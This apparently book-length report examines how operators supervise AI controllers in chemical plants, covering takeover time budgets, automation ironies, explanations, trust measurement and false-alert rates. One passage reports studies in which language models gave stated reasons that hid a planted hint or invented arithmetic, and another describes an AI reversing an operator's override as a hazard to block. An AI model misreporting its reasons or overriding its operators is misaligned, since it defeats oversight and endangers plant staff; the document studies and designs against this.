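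The evidence from Yokkaichi doesn't clearly show how well an AI model copes with drift. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the 2022 shutdown. But its later account, based on interviews with plant staff, says that a revised and more stable version began operating in April 2022, after that shutdown. Most of the year-long test therefore appears to have used the revised version, and the original might not have lasted as well. The staff were also building another model, and planned to return to the current one if the new one didn't work.

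## What the supervising operator must notice, and when to take over

The limits, filters and fallbacks around an AI controller don't catch every failure. The operator has to recognise the rest and take control while there is still time to return the process to a safe state.

### The steps of a takeover

In a takeover, the operator notices that something is wrong, finds the cause, decides what to do and acts. The process then takes time to respond. On the example reactor, the operator might see that the cooling valve is unusually far open, work out that a pump is failing, and start the standby pump. Some minutes then pass before enough cold water reaches the jacket to bring the temperature down.

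Operators can run out of time at any step. In November 2024, a reactor making caramel colouring exploded at a Givaudan plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two people in the control room. An ordinary programmable controller was running the batch. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the reactor's vent valve closed at 2:39 pm without a command. A minute later the controller sent a command to open it fully, but it stayed shut. Operators saw the pressure and temperature climbing. At 2:53 a technician tried to move the valve with a wrench, and the reactor burst at 2:57.

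The staff had noticed the problem, but they were still diagnosing it when the reactor burst. The site's procedures required them to evacuate once the pressure or temperature passed its safe operating limit. But the plant had no alarms at those limits, and operators had not received proper training on what exceeding them meant. Operators need a point at which they stop looking for the cause and shut down or leave.

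In the 2007 accident at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, the delay was in deciding what to do. An operator had a colleague phone the company's two owners, who were off site, to report a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst, and four people died. CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) found that the operating procedures had no emergency instructions for loss of cooling, although earlier versions had told operators to fully open the water supply and a bypass.

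The board's laboratory tests also showed that a second, more violent reaction began in the T2 mixture at about 200 °C. Once it started, probably no relief device at the plant's set pressure could have saved the reactor. The deadline for a takeover is therefore the last moment when the operator's action can still work, which may be well before the explosion.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes takeovers harder, writing mainly about process plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks that they can't automate. These tend to be the rare, difficult cases, and the operator no longer does the routine work that would have been practice for them.

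Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has watched an automated process for a long time may control it like a beginner after taking over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. The overshooting makes it hard to tell whether a swing in temperature comes from a fault or from the operator's own last adjustment.

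The operator also needs to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over starts without that understanding.

Asking operators to watch more carefully is not a realistic solution. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also can't check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

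But the results may look acceptable for too long, because automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. This happened on a China Airlines Boeing 747 in February 1985, after one engine lost thrust over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying while the captain was preoccupied with the engine, and then he lost control. The crew recovered the aircraft, but two people were seriously injured. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, listed the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

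Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. Operators now rarely run the ENEOS distillation column by hand, so it is a good candidate for that investment.

### Evidence on awareness

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, applied later research on this problem to process control. People who only supervise tend to respond more slowly to a failure and may not know how to correct it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had found that situation awareness and performance after a failure both declined as automation took over more of a task, and that intermediate levels preserved them better.

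The broadest summary is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by a measure of how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

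| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The team calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The result for awareness was barely statistically significant. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain.

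The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence. Supervised AI control involves choosing actions, but so does AI advice that recommends an action.

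Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator and got a different result. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and their handling of failures did not get measurably worse.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in that study, which helped crews carry out procedures, never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead. For the awareness measure, crews said which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With only eight crews in each group, the study could also have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the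 effect holds in real, complex workplaces.

An operator supervising an AI controller has to handle both failures in the plant and mistakes by the AI. The nuclear study gives some reason for optimism about cases where, for example, a cooling pump fails while the AI works properly. So does *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.), which found that more automation reduced workload in both normal and disrupted running of a complex control task. The meta-analysis is the better guide to mistakes by the AI, and its results are less encouraging.

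Software developers who supervise AI coding agents describe a similar problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects accounts from developers who feel so distant from the code that they struggle to find even simple faults. This evidence is self-reported rather than measured.

### Evidence on skill

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) distinguishes loss of awareness from loss of skill. An operator who has lost track of the plant's state can catch up within minutes by studying the displays, but recovering a lost skill takes practice.

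The most direct recent evidence on skill comes from doctors who use AI to spot growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Because the study compared two different periods, a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

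*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, which is not a significant difference. Given the margin of error, they may have lost a modest amount of skill, but probably not as much as the doctors in Poland.

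These doctors still handled the instrument and looked for growths themselves while the AI was on, so they kept practising most of the job. An operator who supervises an AI controller may stop practising altogether. Skill loss could therefore be greater in a control room than in either study, although neither study measured it there.

### A time budget for the example reactor

Suppose the example reactor's cooling starts to fail and the temperature becomes dangerous 12 minutes later unless someone or something intervenes. A takeover needs nine minutes, so the alarm has to sound by minute 3:

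latest alarm = 12 − 9 = 3 minutes after the fault begins

The table shows when the operator would finish each step with an alarm at minute 3 and with one at minute 7.

| Step | Time needed | Alarm at minute 3 | Alarm at minute 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 minute | Minute 4 | Minute 8 |
| Diagnose | 3 minutes | Minute 7 | Minute 11 |
| Decide | 1 minute | Minute 8 | Minute 12 |
| Act | 1 minute | Minute 9 | Minute 13 |
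| Wait for the process to respond | 3 minutes | Minute 12 | Minute 16 |

Masking can cause the later alarm. As the pump weakens, the controller opens the valve further and holds the reactor near 80 °C. The temperature reaches the alarm limit only after the valve is fully open. If the alarm sounds at minute 7, the operator has only just decided what to do when the temperature becomes dangerous, and finishes taking over four minutes too late.

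This is a pessimistic case, because the controller's extra cooling would probably postpone the dangerous temperature as well as the alarm. If it postponed both by four minutes, the operator would still have nine minutes, which is enough to finish in time. Engineers can simulate the fault to find out how long the cooling delays each one.

Even when the alarm sounds at minute 3, many takeovers will finish late if nine minutes is only the average time they take. The budget should use a time that nearly all operators can achieve. The SIS should still stop the reaction when a takeover is late, but each late takeover puts a demand on it.

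### Earlier warnings and earlier handovers

Because the temperature stays near 80 °C while the controller compensates, operators also need to see how much it is compensating. A display could compare the cooling valve's position with its normal position for the current feed rate and water temperature. If the valve is normally half open and opens past 80% at minute 2, an alarm then lets the operator finish at minute 11, with a minute to spare. Bainbridge likewise recommended that automatic systems monitor the process for unusual movements and fail in an obvious way.

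The display should also show the valve's actual position as well as the position the controller has commanded. At Louisville, 17 minutes before the reactor burst, the controller was commanding the vent valve to open fully while the pressure kept rising. The plant did not record the valve's actual position. An alarm for a mismatch between the commanded and actual positions might have directed staff to the valve much sooner.

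A fixed alarm at 80% would also sound on hot afternoons when nothing had failed, and operators would learn to ignore it. An alarm based on the remaining margin needs to allow for the weather and be worth the attention it takes from other alarms.

The AI should hand over while it can still hold the temperature. If it waits until the cooling valve is fully open, the operator receives a reactor that is already heating up and has no spare cooling. With an early handover, the AI can keep controlling the reactor until the operator confirms the takeover, and the screen can summarise what the AI has changed in the past hour. If nobody confirms, an automatic fallback has to act. Early handovers will sometimes be unnecessary, but they give operators practice.

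For faults that leave little time, operators can learn one response well enough to carry it out before diagnosing the fault. Suppose operators of the example reactor stop the feed as soon as the alarm sounds. Noticing and acting take a minute each and the process responds in three, so without diagnosis the takeover needs five minutes instead of nine. Even an alarm at minute 7 would then be just early enough. The plant loses some production each time, and the response has to be safe for every fault that can set off the alarm. Bainbridge recommended such responses for buying time, but said that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response.

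### Practice and staffing

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator where manual control is impractical. A simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so drills also have to teach general ways of working through unfamiliar problems. A plant can use the same drills to time its operators and check whether the nine minutes in its time budget is accurate.

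Manual running reduces output. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes an economic model in which a firm gives up some current output to keep its workers engaged, because this builds the skill it will need when the AI fails. If five shift teams each run the example reactor by hand for one hour a week and lose 5% of its output during that hour, the plant loses about 0.15% of its weekly production. That loss is worth accepting if the practice keeps takeovers within the time budget and is done when the reactor has plenty of spare cooling.

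Staffing is harder to get right, because an AI controller makes the operator look underused. Kaber and Endsley note that companies often automate to reduce workload and therefore staff. One operator could watch many reactors on a quiet day, but may not be able to act in time when two need help at once. Suppose two reactors share a cooling-water supply, and the supply fails. The alarms sound at minute 3, and the operator diagnoses the common cause and acts on one reactor by minute 9. The operator decides what to do about the other and acts by minute 11, but it recovers at minute 14, two minutes too late.

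Two reactors would therefore need an alarm by minute 1, and three would need one before the fault began. The number of units per operator should depend on the worst upset that could affect several units at once, not on the average workload. A drilled response or an automatic shutdown could let one operator supervise more reactors, because the operator would have less to do for each.

### Does supervising ordinary loops prepare operators for AI?

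These problems are arguably not new. Operators already supervise hundreds of automatic loops, and Bainbridge was describing conventional automation. An ordinary PID controller would also mask a weakening pump by opening the cooling valve. Plants have long used alarms, trend displays and manual control to deal with this.

The reply works well for a narrow controller such as the one at Yokkaichi, because operators can see both the liquid level and the two valves that the AI moves. Their main problem is staying in practice.

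Trouble is harder to spot with a learned controller that has many outputs. A PID loop usually moves one valve, so a fully open valve is a clear sign of trouble. An AI controller might respond to a weakening pump by opening the valve, reducing the feed and lowering the setpoint, each only slightly, so that no single change looks unusual. Model predictive control can do this too, but engineers can inspect its model and limits to find out why it made a move.

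A learned controller can also make a poor choice in unfamiliar conditions without reaching any limit, leaving the operator no obvious sign of the problem. Retraining may change how the controller behaves, so an operator's experience with the previous version could be misleading. Operators of ordinary control loops keep thinking about the process because they choose the setpoints, and an AI that chooses them takes over much of that work.

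None of the experiments described here had operators take over a chemical process from a learned controller. A plant could test the reply on its own simulator. It would give operators the same cooling failure under ordinary control loops and under AI control, then compare how long they take to notice it and recover.

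## What operators need explained and how far they should trust the AI

With AI advice, the operator has to decide whether to follow a recommendation now. Under supervised AI control, the AI has already acted, and the operator has to judge whether it is still handling the situation and what it will do next. A useful explanation helps the operator make that decision or judgment in time.

### What an explanation should contain

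The table shows what the example reactor's AI could display in two situations. In the first, the temperature reading has reached 84 °C and the AI recommends opening the bypass around the cooling valve. In the second, the AI is lowering the setpoint on a hot afternoon.

| | AI advice: open the bypass | Supervised AI control: setpoint going to 78 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Reading of 84 °C and rising; valve signalled fully open | Cooling water warming; valve opening steadily |
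| Rival diagnoses | Stuck valve or faulty sensor; a separate gauge would tell them apart | Hot weather or a weakening pump |
| Confidence | 70% for the stuck valve | 90% for hot weather |
| Predicted course | With the bypass, 80 °C in ten minutes; without it, the 90 °C trip limit in six | Setpoint at 78 °C in 20 minutes; valve back to 75% open within the hour |
| Nearness to limits | 6 °C below the trip | Valve 85% open |
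| Unfamiliar conditions | None | Water at 29 °C; training covered 10 °C to 28 °C |

For advice, the rival diagnosis is probably the most valuable item, because it gives the operator something to check. An operator who sees only "stuck valve" has little reason to look at the separate gauge. *OperAItor* describes a language-model agent that ranks the faults in a catalogue, gives the evidence for and against each, and suggests checks that would distinguish them. But an agent restricted to a catalogue can't name a fault outside it, so the display also needs an entry for "none of these".

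For supervised control, the AI's prediction of what will happen next matters more, because the operator can test it without understanding the model. If the AI predicts that a valve will be 75% open within the hour and the valve is still 90% open when the hour is up, either the AI or the plant has a problem.

Natarajan and colleagues consider transparency and explainability crucial for AI-in-the-loop systems, but for human-in-the-loop systems they emphasise the credibility of the people who guide the AI. That division suits a video recommender, which users might mislead with bad corrections, better than a reactor, because an operator supervising the AI also needs explanations to recognise its mistakes.

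### Fitting the explanation to the time available

*XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (2021), a paper on explainable AI (XAI) by Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues at ABB, argues that explanations should depend on who needs them and how quickly. Process engineers can often study a fault at length, while operators must respond quickly. Operators therefore mostly need local explanations, which cover one prediction, and have less use for global ones, which describe the whole model. The team knew of only one XAI publication that had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

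In the reactor's time budget, diagnosis takes three of the nine minutes an operator needs to take over. An explanation that takes a minute to read is worth showing only if it shortens the diagnosis by more than a minute. During a fast upset, the screen might show only the action, the deadline and one check. When the cooling margin is shrinking over an hour, the operator has time to read everything in the table.

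Kotriwala and colleagues suggest letting users start with a simple explanation and open more detail if they want it. They also cite evidence that greater transparency can make people worse at detecting a model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloads them.

### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation because people can inspect how they work. For example, the formaldehyde-plant adviser uses an influence diagram, which shows which causes are linked to which readings. Mietkiewicz and colleagues chose this kind of model partly because people in safety-critical work are reluctant to adopt systems they can't interpret.

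RL can also produce a readable controller if it only tunes an operating recipe. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* reports that this approach needs much less data than ordinary RL and handles limits better. It is also less flexible, because it can't produce a strategy that the recipe's structure rules out.

A model that engineers can read may still be useless to an operator during an upset. The influence diagram contains large probability tables, which an operator will not work through while the reactor is heating up. Readability mainly helps engineers find errors before the AI goes into service.

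### Explanations computed afterwards

Neural networks are too complicated to interpret directly, so engineers use a second method to explain their outputs. The most common, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed to an output. A popular version, SHAP, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose the AI forecasts that the reactor will reach 86 °C in ten minutes, when its usual forecast is 80 °C. It would forecast 82 °C if given only the valve position, and 81 °C if given only the water temperature. The valve position therefore adds 2 °C if it comes first and 5 °C if it comes after the water temperature, an average of 3.5 °C. The water temperature adds 1 °C if it comes first and 4 °C if it comes second, an average of 2.5 °C. The two averages add up to the 6 °C difference.

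Attribution methods show the operator which readings to look at first. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) compares SHAP with another attribution method on a simulated chemical plant. The two methods mostly picked out the same readings, but SHAP sometimes came closer to the root cause.

But an attribution describes the model, and the model may be wrong about the plant. Kotriwala and colleagues also note that these methods change inputs one at a time and so create combinations that could never occur. On the reactor, SHAP might test a closed cooling valve with a normal temperature and full production. The model was never trained on such a state, so its output may distort the attribution.

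A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the AI's output. For example, an operator might learn that the AI would have left the setpoint at 80 °C if the cooling water had been 2 °C cooler. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) discusses pulp-mill operators who accept or reject an AI's recommendations. It suggests counterfactuals for when the AI's output is not what the operator expected.

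Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, combined several methods to explain an RL controller that regulates water levels in four connected tanks. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model picks a suitable tool. One tool computes attributions. Another simulates what will happen next and shows which part of the reward the controller expects to earn, and when. A third simulates an alternative, such as a more cautious controller:

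new action = previous new action + α × (the AI's action − previous new action)

If the AI cuts the reactor's setpoint from 80 °C to 78 °C in one step, a cautious version with α = 0.5 would go to 79 °C, then 78.5 °C, then 78.25 °C. The operator could compare the two simulated temperature curves and see what the faster cut gains.

The language model matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations qualitatively, so their results don't show that operators would make better decisions with them. The forecasts are also only as accurate as the simulator. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactuals have helped people understand RL agents in user studies, but only in simple settings such as Atari games. A system of four water tanks is more like a chemical plant than those games are, but it is still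 much simpler than a plant.

### What process operators made of the explanations

In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) showed a forecasting model to 14 control-room operators, eight from a copper-mining company and six from a pulp producer. The display ranked the sensors by their importance to the forecast. Most operators didn't understand the ranking at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often took importance to mean causation, so some were puzzled that the pulp's current quality was important for forecasting its future quality. Operators also sometimes mistook the range showing the forecast's past accuracy for the range in which they should keep the process.

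The most serious misunderstanding was about what the AI could do. The model could only predict, but most participants thought it adjusted the important variables itself to improve the result, and a few believed it could act directly on the process. An operator who believes this might wait for the AI to correct a problem it can only forecast, so the display should state first whether the AI or the operator has to act.

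*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with the same operators. The researchers covered the forecast with paper and asked the operators to work it out from the explanations. Only 4 of 13 did so, while the others looked at the sensors they normally relied on and predicted the process themselves. An operator can pass this test without understanding the model if the model's forecast is right, so Brorsson and colleagues recommend including wrong forecasts.

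Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators will trust a model more if its explanations feature the variables the operators consider essential, even when the model weighs those variables differently. That would be a risky way to gain trust, because a familiar-sounding explanation could lead an operator to rely on a forecast that depends on something else.

In a follow-up study, *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) began by interviewing and observing ten pulp-mill operators to learn how they already diagnosed problems. When a value drifted, the operators first plotted up to eight hours of data for related variables. If that didn't reveal the cause, they looked back weeks, months or even a year for a similar episode and checked what had worked then.

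The team built a display that finds five past episodes in which the pulp quality stayed in the desired range, and lets operators compare them with the present. Four of the five operators who tried it said that past episodes and sensor importance together best helped them understand the forecast. Three found the past episodes alone most useful for deciding what to adjust. They wanted more context, because sensor data may not show what made a past episode different. For example, last summer's successful response to warm water on the reactor may have depended on a standby pump that is now out for repair.

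Five people are too few to settle which display is best, and some sensor names in the prototype were wrong. Still, the approach gives operators evidence they know how to judge. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) finds that people on the factory floor can rarely act on the output of attribution methods such as SHAP. Its example is a worker-fatigue monitor that shows a fatigue score but not how to change the work.

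### A language model's stated reasons

A language model can turn any of this into fluent text, which is fairly safe when the model only rewords results from another system. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a small model wrote descriptions of faults and responses for operators, using only entries from a structured database of the plant. A qualitative check found no invented equipment or failure modes, but an error in the database would still pass into the text.

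Language models are less reliable when they explain their own decisions. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that these steps often don't match what produced the answer. In one experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model worked backwards from a suggested answer and invented arithmetic that led to it.

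A plant could easily create the same conditions. Suppose a note in the reactor's maintenance log says "probably the pump again". A language model might diagnose a pump fault because of the note, but give the temperature trend as its reason. An operator who checked the trend would find that it fits the diagnosis, and wouldn't know the diagnosis came from a colleague's guess.

Those two models date from 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size. Barez and colleagues still consider written reasoning useful for communication and monitoring, but want it verified separately before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

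One way to check a stated reason is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this method. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the names had misled it. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI predict the effect of such changes.

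Engineers could run the reactor diagnosis several times with the maintenance note and several times without it. They would need repeated runs because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs. If the model stopped naming the pump as the cause without the note, the display could warn the operator that the diagnosis depends on the note.

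### Do explanations improve decisions?

People often accept more of an AI's advice when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the advice is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict incomes or exam results with help from a language model. Neutrally worded explanations made participants follow the AI more often but did not significantly change their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed participants down.

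*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a somewhat better result. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. Explanations improved decisions overall, but the paper cautions that this doesn't mean they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

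Evidence may affect people's reliance on an AI differently from explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Explanations based on examples or feature importance generally had no effect on whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Two measures that take more effort did help: making people think before accepting the advice, for instance by committing to their own answer first, and offering a second opinion.

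Twenty of the 22 studies used novices. Trained operators know the process and could make better use of explanations, although the pulp and mining studies suggest that they often ignore the kinds they are given. For now, the strongest case is for explanations that give operators something to check, because a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis could do harm.

### Calibrated trust and how to measure it

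*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, is the standard account of how much people should trust automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People tend to misuse a system they trust too much and leave it unused if they trust it too little.

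Trust also has to vary with circumstances. An operator might rightly trust the reactor's AI to hold the temperature during steady operation, distrust it during start-up, and trust it less when the cooling water is warmer than any in the AI's training data. A single level of trust, even if correct on average, would be wrong in all three cases.

Questionnaires measure how much operators say they trust the AI, but safety depends on what they do. Raees and Papangelis conclude that reported trust doesn't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, and a participant in the formaldehyde-plant trials ignored the AI but still rated it highly. A plant therefore needs to record what operators do when the AI is right separately from what they do when it is wrong.

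| | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | How often operators accept it | How often they accept it anyway |
| Supervised AI control | How often operators override it needlessly | How often they override it, and how long they take |

Suppose two operators each receive 100 recommendations in a simulator, 80 right and 20 wrong. Anna accepts 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 68 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. Anna agrees with the AI more often, but Ben makes more correct choices, 82 to 78.

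On a plant where the AI is right 95% of the time, the ranking reverses. If both behave as they did in the simulator, Anna is correct in about 91% of cases and Ben in 84%, even though she still accepts nine out of ten wrong recommendations. Counting correct choices would therefore reward uncritical acceptance of a good AI, so the measure has to include how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following wrong advice does 20 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, Anna's mistakes do about 95 units of harm per 100 recommendations and Ben's about 44.

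Agreement can also be a coincidence. An operator who had already decided to lower the setpoint isn't relying on the AI when it recommends the same thing. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore record a person's decision before and after the advice. Two measures then separate the cases that matter:

reliance on the AI = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

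self-reliance = right first decisions kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

An operator with calibrated trust would score high on both. Collecting the operator's first decision takes time, so a plant should do it in a simulator rather than during a real upset.

For supervised control, how quickly operators intervene matters as much as how often they override the AI. In the example reactor's time budget, an override after minute 8 comes too late, so it should count as a failure in the record even though the operator was right to distrust the AI.

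### Why most alerts can be false

Operators also need to know how much an alert is worth, and a model's accuracy can be a very misleading guide. Suppose an AI checks the reactor every ten minutes for the start of an upset. It catches 95% of upsets and raises a false alert in 2% of normal periods. One period in 1,000 holds an upset, which is about one upset a week. In 100,000 periods, the results would be:

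| | Upset | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alert | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

chance that an alert is right = 95 / 2,093 = about 4.5%

The operator gets about three alerts a day, with about 21 false alerts for every real one. The model classifies 98% of periods correctly, but normal periods are so common that even a small rate of false alerts produces far more alerts than the upsets do.

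Catching more upsets would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, which would be only 4.8% even if the model caught every upset. Cutting false alerts from 2% to 0.1% of normal periods would raise that share to 49%. A supplier who reports only how many upsets a model predicted therefore leaves out the false alert rate, which matters more.

The same effect can make the model's stated confidence badly wrong. If engineers test it on equal numbers of upset and normal periods, about 98% of its alerts will be right. A model that learned its confidence from such data could show "98% certain" on the operator's screen when the true chance of an upset is 4.5%. Engineers need to adjust the figure for how often upsets happen at the plant, then check it against the plant's records.

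An alert that is usually false can still be useful, because it raises the estimated chance of an upset from 0.1% to 4.5%. Suppose an unhandled upset costs $400,000 and an unnecessary shutdown costs $40,000. Shutting down is worthwhile only if the chance of an upset is above 10%, so the operator shouldn't shut down on the alert alone. But the operator can check the water flow in a minute at almost no cost. If the flow is low in 90% of upsets and in 5% of false alerts, a low reading raises the estimated chance to about 46%, which justifies a shutdown unless the operator has a cheaper remedy.

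Operators may stop checking alerts. Someone who dismisses every alert will be right more than 95% of the time, but will miss every upset the AI detects. The display could help by calling the alert a prompt to check the flow instead of an upset warning, and by using an alarm only when the flow is also low.

When the AI gives no alert, the chance of an upset is about 0.005%. But the AI misses one upset in 20, which amounts to about one missed upset every 20 weeks, so the plant's ordinary alarms have to stay in service.

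### When the operator and the AI disagree

A sensible rule is to take an action that is safe under both diagnoses while someone finds out which is right. In the bypass example, the AI suspects a stuck valve and the operator suspects a faulty sensor. Opening the bypass is dangerous if the sensor is faulty, and waiting is dangerous if the valve is stuck. Stopping the feed is safe in both cases. It reduces the heat if the valve is stuck and keeps unreacted material from building up if the reactor is too cold. The plant loses some production while a field operator reads the separate gauge.

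Operators also need a deadline for resolving a disagreement with the AI. The reactor's time budget leaves four minutes to diagnose the fault and decide what to do. If the disagreement is still unresolved by then, the operator should stop the feed or shut down.

Under supervised control, the AI must not reverse an operator's override. If the operator restores the setpoint to 80 °C and the AI changes it back to 78 °C five minutes later, each could keep reversing the other's change. The DCS should block the AI from changing that setpoint until the operator releases it. The AI can still display its forecast and warn the operator if the override is moving the process toward a limit.

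Operators who repeatedly disagree with the system often switch it off. Kotriwala and colleagues call this a known problem with model predictive control and expect it to happen with unexplained machine-learning models too. Engineers should therefore review overrides regularly. A cluster of overrides on hot days might reveal that the AI handles warm cooling water badly, or that operators misunderstand what it is doing.

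The operators in the mining and pulp study wanted an easy way to give feedback and to know what effect it had. *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators* (2025) describes pulp-mill operators helping to design these tools from the start. The AI shouldn't learn automatically from each override, though, because the operator is sometimes wrong.

### From silent running to control

A plant can introduce an AI in stages, so that operators can base their trust on its record. In the first stage, silent running, the AI receives live data and records its outputs, but operators don't see them. Engineers then compare the outputs with what happened.

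In the example, a month would bring about 86 false alerts, which is enough to measure their rate. Measuring the miss rate takes much longer, because six months would bring only about 26 upsets. Even if the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could be as high as 11%. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% would take 59 upsets without a miss, or more than a year. Engineers can add simulated upsets to shorten this time, but these test the AI only on faults that someone has thought of.

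Silent running also can't show what would have happened if the plant had followed the AI's recommendations, because it followed the operators' actions instead. The second stage is therefore advice, in which operators see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them. The plant records which ones they accept, which they reject and why. At the ENEOS distillation column, this stage lasted six months.

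In the third stage, the AI takes control within narrow limits. It might start with reactor setpoints between 79 °C and 81 °C, during day shifts when the reactor is running steadily, and gain a wider range if operators rarely have to correct it. Before each step, the plant should decide what results would justify it, such as a maximum rate of false alerts and a minimum share of wrong actions that operators catch in time.

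A good AI will rarely take wrong actions in real operation, so operators need to see some in the simulator. Otherwise, the plant may give the AI control just when months of correct advice have made the operators least likely to catch a mistake.

The stages should also work in reverse. If engineers retrain the model, replace the catalyst or change the cooling system, the old record no longer fully applies. The AI can then go back to advice or silent running until it has a new record.

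## The safety argument for AI advice

The usual case for treating AI advice as low-risk has three premises:

- The AI cannot move a valve.
- A competent operator checks each recommendation before acting on it.
- The plant's existing protection layers stay as they were.

If all three hold, a bad recommendation should do little harm, and the example reactor should be at least as safe as before, with one accident in 10,000 years.

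### The AI cannot move a valve

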